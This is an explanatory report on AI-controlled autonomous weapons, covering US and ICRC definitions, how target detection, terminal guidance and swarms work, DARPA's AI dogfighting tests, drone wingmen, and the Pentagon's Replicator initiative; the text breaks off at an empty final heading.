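# Military research and the development of AI-controlled autonomous weapons

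## What is an autonomous weapon, and who develops it?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). A sea mine that explodes under any ship that passes over it fits the definition, as does the gun that US warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs use AI to recognise targets in camera or radar images, and armed forces want them for attack as well as defence. States have argued for more than a decade over whether to restrict autonomous weapons, and part of the argument is about how to define them.

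### Definitions

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that dropping "human" makes no practical difference, because the revision defines an operator as a person.

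Under the directive, a human-supervised autonomous weapon is still an autonomous weapon. Its operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions, but the weapon does not need the operator's permission to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank, wherever it is found, does not. Within that limit, the weapon can search for, identify and rank targets, choose when to fire, and steer itself to the target its operator selected.

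Many people know these classes by other names. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human "in the loop", human-supervised ones to a human "on the loop", and fully autonomous ones to a human "out of the loop". US policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to popular belief. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the 2012 directive never uses the phrase and bans nothing, though it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service reads it, a commander can meet that standard by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates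 by itself.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, but from the user's perspective. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the heat signature, shape or speed of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The ICRC's definition includes mines, which have harmed civilians more than any other autonomous weapon, but the US directive does not apply to them.

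Neither text makes classification easy. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether "select" in the US definition really means "detect". The 2023 glossary partly answers her by defining target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", but a machine that fires at everything matching its profile may detect and select a target in the same step. Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch are even harder to classify. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile would seem to be autonomous if fired into an area where nobody knows what its seeker will detect. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on how people use it. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain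 Elusive* argues that many existing weapons fit several US definitions, depending on their operating mode.

### One attack, step by step

US Air Force doctrine divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew from a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) records that "engage" and "assess" came later.

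If the target is an air-defence radar mounted on a truck, a sensor first picks up something that may be the truck (find). Analysts or software establish where and what it is (fix), and keep it in view as it drives (track). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends to do. Staff then match a weapon to the truck and validate the truck as a target by checking that destroying it still serves the commander's objectives, that its position is accurate, that the attack will not disrupt other friendly operations, and that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit the attack. Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. A person or a machine then fires (engage),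 and a sensor observes the result (assess). The steps can overlap, and the whole sequence may have to be completed within minutes if the target is fleeting.

A strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003 illustrates the pace of an attack run by people. According to *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., commanders diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and the bomber had struck the site by 3 p.m. About four-fifths of that hour passed before the aircraft changed course. Saddam survived, and US soldiers captured him that December.

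Who or what can take each step differs by class:

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous weapon | Human-supervised autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, watching video | Person or machine | Machine, in an area a person has set | Machine, in an area a person has set |
| Fix | Person | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Person, often with software | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
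| Target | Person | Person selects the target | Machine selects; person can veto | Machine selects |
| Engage | Person fires | Machine may time the shot and steer | Machine fires; person can halt it | Machine fires |
| Assess | Person | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine, or another sensor if the weapon destroys itself |

Most of the difference is in the "target" row. A remotely piloted drone may have no crew aboard and fly a thousand miles from its pilot, but a person still chooses what it hits. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, makes the same point about "fire-and-forget" bombs and about munitions that circle over a battlefield until the right moment to strike. These weapons can steer or wait autonomously, but a person has already designated the target.

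A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on, but does not fire anything itself. Both definitions exclude it, though it may shape an attack more than many weapons do, because it can do most of the finding, fixing and tracking and can draft the target list. The best-known AI models have been used for this kind of support. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the department was not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, has listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's military uses.

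### Autonomy before machine learning

A weapon needs little technology to be autonomous, as mines show. A mine's sensor may register only weight, contact or a magnetic field, and its target profile is a threshold above which it explodes. It cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, and it stays active long after the person who laid it has left.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes how the gun automatically searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at a target, then judges whether it has destroyed it, which covers the whole kill chain. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. The gun identifies targets from radar measurements, and a small, very fast object heading for a warship at sea is unlikely to be civilian. At its full rate of 4,500 rounds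 a minute, it empties its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds, which leaves little time for people to confer. The 1999 version gave operators a larger role. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's account, describes added control stations where operators can see and identify targets before the gun engages them. An added sensor also let the gun engage helicopters and small boats, which are much easier to confuse with civilian traffic.

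Israel's Harpy extended autonomy from defensive weapons to offensive ones. It is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds or receives a target, and it homes in on the emissions of enemy radars. The Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021) gives its loitering time as up to two and a half hours and places it between classes because its users commonly program specific objectives before launch. Under the US definitions, its class depends on how it is programmed. A Harpy resembles a semi-autonomous weapon when its crew sends it against one known radar, but it selects its own target when they send it to destroy any radar of a certain type that switches on.

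All three work because the target can be recognized by a simple signal. Most military targets can't be. A parked truck, for example, emits nothing and looks much like other trucks. Machine learning replaces the engineer's hand-written rule with a statistical one derived from many example images, so that a weapon with a cheap camera can pick out a vehicle from different angles, partly hidden or against clutter. This makes autonomy feasible against more kinds of targets and in more places. It also makes the weapon harder to predict, because nobody can read the learned rule as they could read a threshold, and conditions that the examples did not cover may cause unforeseen errors. The ICRC is most worried by systems that continue learning after activation, and doubts that such a weapon could be lawful if its user cannot understand or limit its effects.

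### From idea to fielded weapon

Research agencies take on risky early research. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs no laboratories and pays companies and universities to attempt projects that may well fail. A successful project usually ends in a demonstration, after which one of the armed services must be willing to pay for the result. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the Ministry of Defence, conducts and commissions research and advises the forces on what is worth buying. Service laboratories such as the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Naval Research Laboratory do more applied work on sensors, guidance and software for their own service's aircraft and ships.

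In China, the military does more of this work itself. The Academy of Military Sciences, under the Central Military Commission, studies both military doctrine and technology, and the National University of Defense Technology trains officers and conducts weapons research. State-owned arms companies build most of the hardware.

Procurement offices turn a promising prototype into a requirement, a contract and a budget. Private contractors do most of the engineering and often support the product for decades. The Phalanx, for example, has been in production since 1978 and passed from General Dynamics to Hughes to Raytheon. Testers then check whether the weapon works. Under the Department of Defense directive, the under secretary for research and engineering sets research priorities for autonomy and also oversees the minimum thresholds for its risk and reliability, so one office both promotes and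 restrains the technology. A separate director of operational testing judges whether the weapons under the director's oversight work in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat them.

The Pentagon is rearranging parts of this system. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 memorandum under which a small central office will coordinate investment in autonomy and a joint task force will handle operational testing, while the services' buying organisations keep most of the procurement money. Ukraine has further shortened the path from workshop to front line. Brave1, a government platform that dates from 2023, gives grants to start-ups, arranges trials with military units and connects developers to buyers, so that developers can send a design to the front and correct it while the war goes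 on.

### The case for and against

The war in Ukraine has made jamming the most vivid reason for developing autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and an enemy can disable the drone by jamming that link. In War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 argues that this vulnerability makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. The argument is strong, but people sometimes claim it supports more than it does. Terminal guidance, meaning onboard steering in the last part of the flight, lets a drone reach a target its pilot has already selected despite jamming, and the directive counts that as semi-autonomous. Jamming calls for an autonomous weapon only when the drone must find its target after losing the link.

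Speed matters most in defence, where a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. The Pentagon now applies this argument to warfare more broadly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, which says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The trade-off is less favourable for attacks on land. Much of the time in a deliberate strike is spent identifying and validating the target, and the same doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

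If every drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits the size of the force. A swarm, a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, would let one operator direct many, and the side that sends these cheap machines loses no lives when they are destroyed. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report on a planned US command for autonomous warfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that the United States needs "both quality and quantity". The report also includes an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure is good evidence that drones are effective, but it does not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones.

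The main legal objection concerns what a commander can know at launch. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. The ICRC argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon has to make those judgments in advance for every strike the weapon might carry out, wherever and whenever it is active. That may be manageable for enemy missiles over open sea, but it is much harder for people, whose status can change in moments if they surrender or are wounded. It is also much harder for ordinary buildings and vehicles, which become military targets only because of how someone uses them.

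Other objections are about reliability and consequences. Software faces unusually hostile conditions in war, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists hacking, spoofing, decoys and unforeseen interactions with the enemy's own systems among the causes of failure. Critics also fear accidental escalation and ask who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that these weapons could reach armed groups and criminal organisations. Many people also believe that a machine should not take a human life without a human decision, however accurate it becomes.

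These objections apply more strongly to some autonomous weapons than to others. According to the ICRC, militaries have typically used autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always under live human supervision. An objection to autonomy itself would also apply to the Phalanx, which few people oppose. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, place, duration and supervision. It is concerned that swarms and loitering munitions used for attack are eroding the limits that made the older weapons tolerable.

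## How does an AI-controlled weapon find and attack a target?

A typical AI-controlled weapon is a small drone that carries a camera, a computer chip and an explosive charge. Software on the chip picks out objects in the camera images, follows one of them from image to image, and steers the drone into it. Much of this software builds on open research into computer vision, so its common failures are publicly known. Larger aircraft carry more sensors, and AI software has flown fighter jets in mock combat in US tests since 2022.

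### Detection and tracking

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* divides target recognition into three steps. The system detects something of interest, classifies it (for example, as a vehicle, person or building), and then tracks its position. In many systems, a program called an object detector does the first two steps together. It is a neural network, a statistical model that developers train on labelled images. For each new image, it produces boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

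Developers have to check scores against real results before anyone can read a score of 0.9 as meaning that the label is right nine times out of ten, and the check holds only for similar conditions. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit that CSIS describes, can recognise infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. A label describes what an object looks like, but whether anyone may lawfully attack it depends on facts that are often not in the picture.

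The software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold that its developers or users set. A tracker then links the remaining boxes across successive images, so that a truck that appears in several images counts as one object. Fluctuating scores make this harder. *Drone Detection and Tracking with YOLO and a Rule-based Method* (2025), a study of cameras that watch for drones, found that a detector's score could drop suddenly between images, so it used two thresholds. A track starts only with a high score, but weaker detections can continue it if they overlap the previous box or look sufficiently like it. If the score falls below the lower threshold, the track ends.

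Distance makes a target harder to detect and track. In *SDG-Track* (2025), a study of tracking drones by camera, a distant drone often fills fewer than 20 by 20 pixels, and sometimes only 4 by 4. Shrinking the image speeds up processing but can erase the target. At full resolution, the detector could make out a target of 12 by 10 pixels, but a small onboard computer could process only about seven images a second, too few for smooth tracking. *Detector-Augmented SAMURAI for Long-Duration Drone Tracking* (2026) found that its tracker failed mostly on very small or partly hidden targets.

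CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that recognition ranges in Ukraine have grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. Fog, rain, snow and darkness shorten them. CSIS says AI can spot some decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles.

A tracker can also follow the wrong object. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) simulated a system that located three drones by radio instead of by camera. Two of the drones shared a single detection in about 74% of the time intervals, and the system gave the three drones four identities. High confidence in such a system means that an object is present, but not that it is the one the user intended. A camera-based tracker could also end up following the wrong truck if a pilot selects one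 in a convoy and the convoy passes behind trees.

### Confidence thresholds and false alarms

Suppose a detector finds 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. A drone carrying it flies over 1,000 objects, 10 of which are targets. The detector flags about 9.5 targets (95% of 10) and 9.9 other objects (1% of 990), so about half its detections are wrong even though both of its error rates look low.

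The reason is that other objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1. If *p* is the proportion of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets the detector finds, and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then the share of detections that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When 500 of the 1,000 objects are targets, 99% of the same detector's detections are correct, but when only one is a target, the share falls to about 9%. A test against a column of tanks in open country is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform over a town.

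Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the system overlook more real targets. The middle row of the table below is the example above, and the error rates in the other two rows are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Targets found | Other objects flagged | Correct detections | False alarms | Share of detections that are right | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
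| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 49.5 | 17% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% | 0.5 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 89% | 2.0 |

*Project SCOUT* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test of a drone meant to intercept other drones. A threshold of 0.06 captured many detections but also let in 30 false positives.

No detection threshold is best for every use. A warship's crew may accept false alarms because a single missed missile could sink the ship, but over a village a false alarm could kill a family. The best threshold also depends on who or what receives the detections. If an analyst has time to check each one, a low threshold mainly adds to the analyst's work. If the weapon attacks whatever passes the threshold, every false alarm could lead to a strike on the wrong object.

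Requiring the detector to flag an object in two images reduces false alarms less than it would if the errors were independent, because a tractor that resembles an armoured vehicle in one image will probably resemble it in the next. With independent errors, this rule would cut the false alarms in the example from 9.9 to about 0.1, and the detector would still find nine of the ten targets. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a heat camera, usually helps more than a second image because it is less likely to fail on the same objects.

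### Terminal guidance and the lost link

In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies the drone by video, selects a target on the screen, and locks the tracker on to it. Terminal guidance software then repeatedly compares the target's position in the image with the drone's course and corrects the course until impact, even if jamming cuts the video link. The Kyiv Independent likens the technique to the focus tracking in ordinary cameras and calls the software fairly simple. The idea predates the current wave of drones. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* points to the Switchblade, an American loitering munition with a special autopilot for its final run. Russia's Tyuvik drones also strike autonomously after an operator determines the target, according to their developers, cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

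People can intervene at several points. Before launch, they can limit the search area, the types of target and the length of the flight. During the search, they can accept or reject the targets the detector identifies. After the drone locks on to a target, they can call off the attack only while their communication link to the drone works. A drone that locks on from one kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to arrive. In that time, a child could walk up to a target vehicle, or its crew could surrender.

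If the link fails before the pilot has selected a target, the drone follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as turning back. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well, so some drones navigate by camera. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes one that compares the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. The drone can then return home or fly on through the jammed area until it regains satellite navigation.

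Developers could also program the drone to look for a target by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. This requires relatively little technical change, because the drone can use the same kind of detector, tracker and steering. ZIR's makers are pursuing this goal. CSIS describes software that would let a drone without communications fly a preloaded mission to find and attack targets in a set zone. Such a drone would still need a better detector, because no pilot would be there to reject false alarms.

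In early 2025 CSIS found that people in Ukraine still made the decisions to engage targets. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who calls the current state "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance.

### How swarms divide their work

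Swarms depend on AI mainly for targeting, distributing tasks, and communication between drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The drones also have to avoid hitting one another.

One computer can assign all the tasks, but then the swarm fails if that computer or its radio fails. In many published methods, the drones instead divide the tasks among themselves through a kind of auction. Suppose three drones have three buildings to search. A human operator only has to name the buildings. Each drone then estimates how much flight time and battery charge it would need for each building and sends its estimates to the others. The drone with the lowest estimate for a building takes it. If one drone crashes, the other two run the auction again and divide its work between them.

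This arrangement makes a swarm hard to disable but also hard to predict. Each drone's actions depend on messages from the others, which may arrive late or not at all. If one bid goes missing, two drones may search the same building and leave another unsearched. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Even when every drone follows its rules correctly, the group can do something nobody intended. For example, each drone may move to fill a gap beside it and open a new gap behind it, until the group has drifted out of its area.

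Sharing data between drones can also spread mistakes. If one drone labels a bus as a troop carrier and passes the label on, several others may head for the bus. Agreement between drones offers little protection if they all run the same detector, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

Engineers call behaviour that arises from such interactions emergent. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a safety problem that needs its own assurance process. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that emergent behaviour can exceed what current testing covers, so nobody can guarantee that such weapons will work as intended in all scenarios. This is true of any weapon, because no test covers every scenario. The more specific problem with emergent behaviour is that a successful test of one drone, or of five, is weak evidence of how fifty will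 behave together.

In early 2025, CSIS found only small-scale swarm experiments in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (November 2026) still describes swarming as "not yet a fully mature class of technology". It adds that designers may intend swarms to succeed by saturation rather than precision, which would make false alarms a more serious concern.

### Software that learns to fly in combat

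A dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, is much harder to automate than steering a weapon into a truck, because the opponent reacts and engineers cannot write a rule for every situation. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and adjusts itself to choose those actions more often. Designers must choose the reward carefully, because a program rewarded only for winning may learn to fly dangerously close to its opponent.

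ACE began in simulation. Eight finalists competed in one-against-one dogfights in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. Their entries ranged from hand-written rules to software that learned the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that used several policies (rules that turn a situation into an action), each trained for one aspect of a fight. The software switched between them as the fight developed. The winner came from Heron Systems, which Shield AI bought in 2021.

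Developers moved from simulation to real flights in December 2022, when they loaded their software into the X-62A, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, it had made 21 test flights for ACE by September 2023, and the team reprogrammed the software almost daily.

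That September the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The software progressed from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the dogfights.

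These flights were good evidence that learned software could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft under supervision, but much weaker evidence that it could win an air war. Kohler does not say in the official account which aircraft won. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A operated without real-world sensors, electronic attack or uncooperative opponents. The software also had no route into regular service. Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the test pilot school, said at the time that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems.

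DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), deals with some of those gaps. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and AIR's programme manager, told Aerospace America that the software on the X-62A had "perfect" information. AIR uses F-16s with their standard sensors, so the software has to work with the same partial information as a human pilot. In the first AI-controlled flight of one of these jets, announced in July 2026, a test pilot took off, handed over control and later took it back to land. DARPA plans to progress from dogfights to combat beyond visual range, first one against one, then two against two and finally four against four, adding jamming and simulated missiles along the way. Valpiani said in the announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it (DARPA, 2026).

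The X-62A has since used real sensor data. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an AI program flew 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, using an infrared sensor to track it. This is a manufacturer's press release, and it does not give the number of failed attempts. In these tests, an intercept meant flying into a tactical position without firing.

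### Drone wingmen

AIR's software is meant to move to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, are in testing and already fly with other companies' software. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) covers the YFQ-44A's first flight test and reports that Anduril stressed its "semiautonomous" piloting. The term describes how the aircraft flies, not the class of semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09.

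The early tests mostly showed that the software and the aircraft worked together. In February 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the YFQ-44A for the first time. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) relays the company's account that the software handled mid-flight changes to its instructions and some initial behaviours. Airforce Technology's *Collins and GA-ASI advance CCA with Sidekick flight demonstration* describes the YFQ-42A operating autonomously for four hours with different software, while a person on the ground managed the mission. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the YFQ-44A has switched from one company's software to another's during a flight. The armed forces could therefore replace the software without replacing the aircraft, but each new version may behave differently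 and need fresh testing.

Later tests came closer to combat. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the Air Force had directed a YFQ-44A from an F-22 fighter in flight. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had flown several of the drones in formation and used tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range.

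Both designs have now fired a missile. In November, the YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, so there was no real aircraft to find or hit. Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft executed "operator commands" precisely, according to an Air Force statement quoted by Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. The launch is evidence that the drone can carry and release a weapon, but not that its software can choose a target.

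### Narrow systems and frontier models

Each of the systems so far does only one job, such as finding vehicles in images or flying a jet. A frontier model such as Claude or GPT is far more general, but it runs on large computers in data centres, so a drone could use one only over a radio link, which jamming can block. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies have instead trained small models on small datasets, because these models run quickly on cheap chips and are easy to update.

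Some weapons already contain narrow AI systems. The Congressional Research Service concluded in April 2026 that frontier models are not publicly known to be in weapons. These models are getting closer to the chain of command, however. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would turn a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for machines, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). OpenAI teamed up with two of the competing companies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI's technology would only translate commands, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. An error in translating a command, such as getting a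 village's name wrong, could still send the drones to the wrong place.

The line between the two kinds of system is less clear in work by Scout AI, an American start-up. In February 2026 it published a demonstration in which its Fury model turned a commander's objective into actions by a ground vehicle and several drones (Scout AI, 2026). Fury is a vision-language-action model. Developers make such a model by taking one that already handles images and text and training it further on robot data, so that it converts video and a written instruction directly into movements (Uncrewed Systems, *Swarm control*). One drone found and blew up an unarmed truck, and TechSpot reported that no human intervened in real time. The demonstration shows that developers can adapt general-purpose AI to direct an attack. But the company ran and filmed the test itself, and nobody was defending or hiding the truck,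 so the test shows little about how often the model would pick the wrong target.

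## What is the United States military building?

The United States is buying cheap attack drones and unmanned boats in growing numbers, testing jet-powered drones that fly beside fighters, and developing software that would let a few people direct many machines at once. Since 2023 the Pentagon has advanced this work through a series of new organisations, and it plans to open a military command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. In 2026 it delivered more than a thousand attack drones to US forces in the Middle East. But by early December, Congress had not approved most of the money for the planned expansion.

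### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of drones within 18 to 24 months, for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere. The drones had to be "attritable", a military term for cheap enough to lose, and large numbers of them would help offset China's bigger stock of ships and missiles.

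In June 2026, Hicks and Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter, published an insider's history of the project. *Move Fast and Scale* describes years of resistance to drones inside the armed services. Robert Gates, an earlier defense secretary, struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that remotely piloted aircraft had a lasting place in their service. The Navy spent more than a decade on a drone to strike targets from aircraft carriers, and ended up with one that refuels other aircraft.

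Replicator had no office or budget line of its own. The services nominated drones they were already developing and bought them through their own programmes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work. Hicks reviewed progress every quarter with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

They expected to save time mainly by running approvals in parallel. Normally, several bodies confirm one after another that the military needs a system. These include a combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in one region or of one kind), the Joint Staff and one of the services. Under Replicator, these bodies could decide together on a secure call. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her announcement. The usual process can take one to two years.

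Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The first drones reached troops in spring 2024. That summer she approved a second group, with more emphasis on software for communication, command and cooperation between different types of drone. By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional arms industry. By then Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had chosen defences against small drones as the subject of a follow-on project, Replicator 2.

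### What Replicator delivered

The two years ended in August 2025. The best public count comes from a former military official at DIU, whom Hicks and Sherman quote. When he left in June 2025, troops had received "hundreds" of systems and the Pentagon had thousands more on contract. Counting only deliveries, Replicator was well short of its target with about two months left. Hicks and Sherman left government in January 2025, when they believed the project was on track. They write that they cannot say whether it met the target on time or, if it didn't, why.

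In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator had fallen behind and that a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), had taken it over. According to a summary by DroneXL, a drone news site, the steering failed on an unmanned boat made by BlackSea Technologies and the boat went adrift. Technical problems delayed the launch of an Anduril drone. Target-recognition software on unmanned boats failed during military drills. The Pentagon bought BlackSea's reconnaissance boat before finding out that the boat lacked the range needed in the Pacific. Three of the roughly one dozen systems under consideration were still in development when officials selected them.

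The failure in target recognition is the most relevant to autonomy, but it is unclear from the summary whether the software missed targets or raised false alarms.

The Pentagon had also not found reliable software to command drones from several makers as one group. Each maker's drone may accept orders, report its position and describe what it sees in a different format, and the software has to reconcile these formats while radio links drop and reconnect. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article, describes this as perhaps the most serious of Replicator's failures. It also says that the chosen drones were too expensive and too slow to make in the numbers Replicator needed. Hicks and Sherman's account of the second group of systems shows that the Pentagon did pay for coordination software, but it evidently still had no reliable product when DAWG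 took over.

Hicks and Sherman attribute much of the difficulty to Congress. Their plan used the ordinary budget process, but Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and passed no regular budget for 2025. The Pentagon ran all that year on a stopgap law that largely froze each budget line. Hicks and Sherman also kept the names and numbers of many systems secret to avoid helping China, so the public record may understate what they achieved.

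They also point to later funding and statements by officials. A July 2025 budget law included $500 million for the same type of drone, and they estimate that it put $4 billion to $8 billion in total into expanding what Replicator had started. Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, told Congress that the project had made "enormous strides". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific region, said in December 2025 that it was "alive".

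Late budgets do not explain a steering failure or software that cannot recognise its targets, though they would slow any programme. Hegseth's praise is somewhat credible because he inherited the project from the other party, but he gave it while asking Congress to pay for thousands more drones. It is hard to tell how much of the later spending Replicator caused, because the war in Ukraine was also pushing the Pentagon towards it.

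Replicator looks better when compared with ordinary weapons programmes. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the largest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO did not assess Replicator, but it found one of Replicator's weaknesses in other programmes. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route began with immature technology, and programmes that GAO reviewed were finishing without anything fit to field.

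### From DAWG to a planned command

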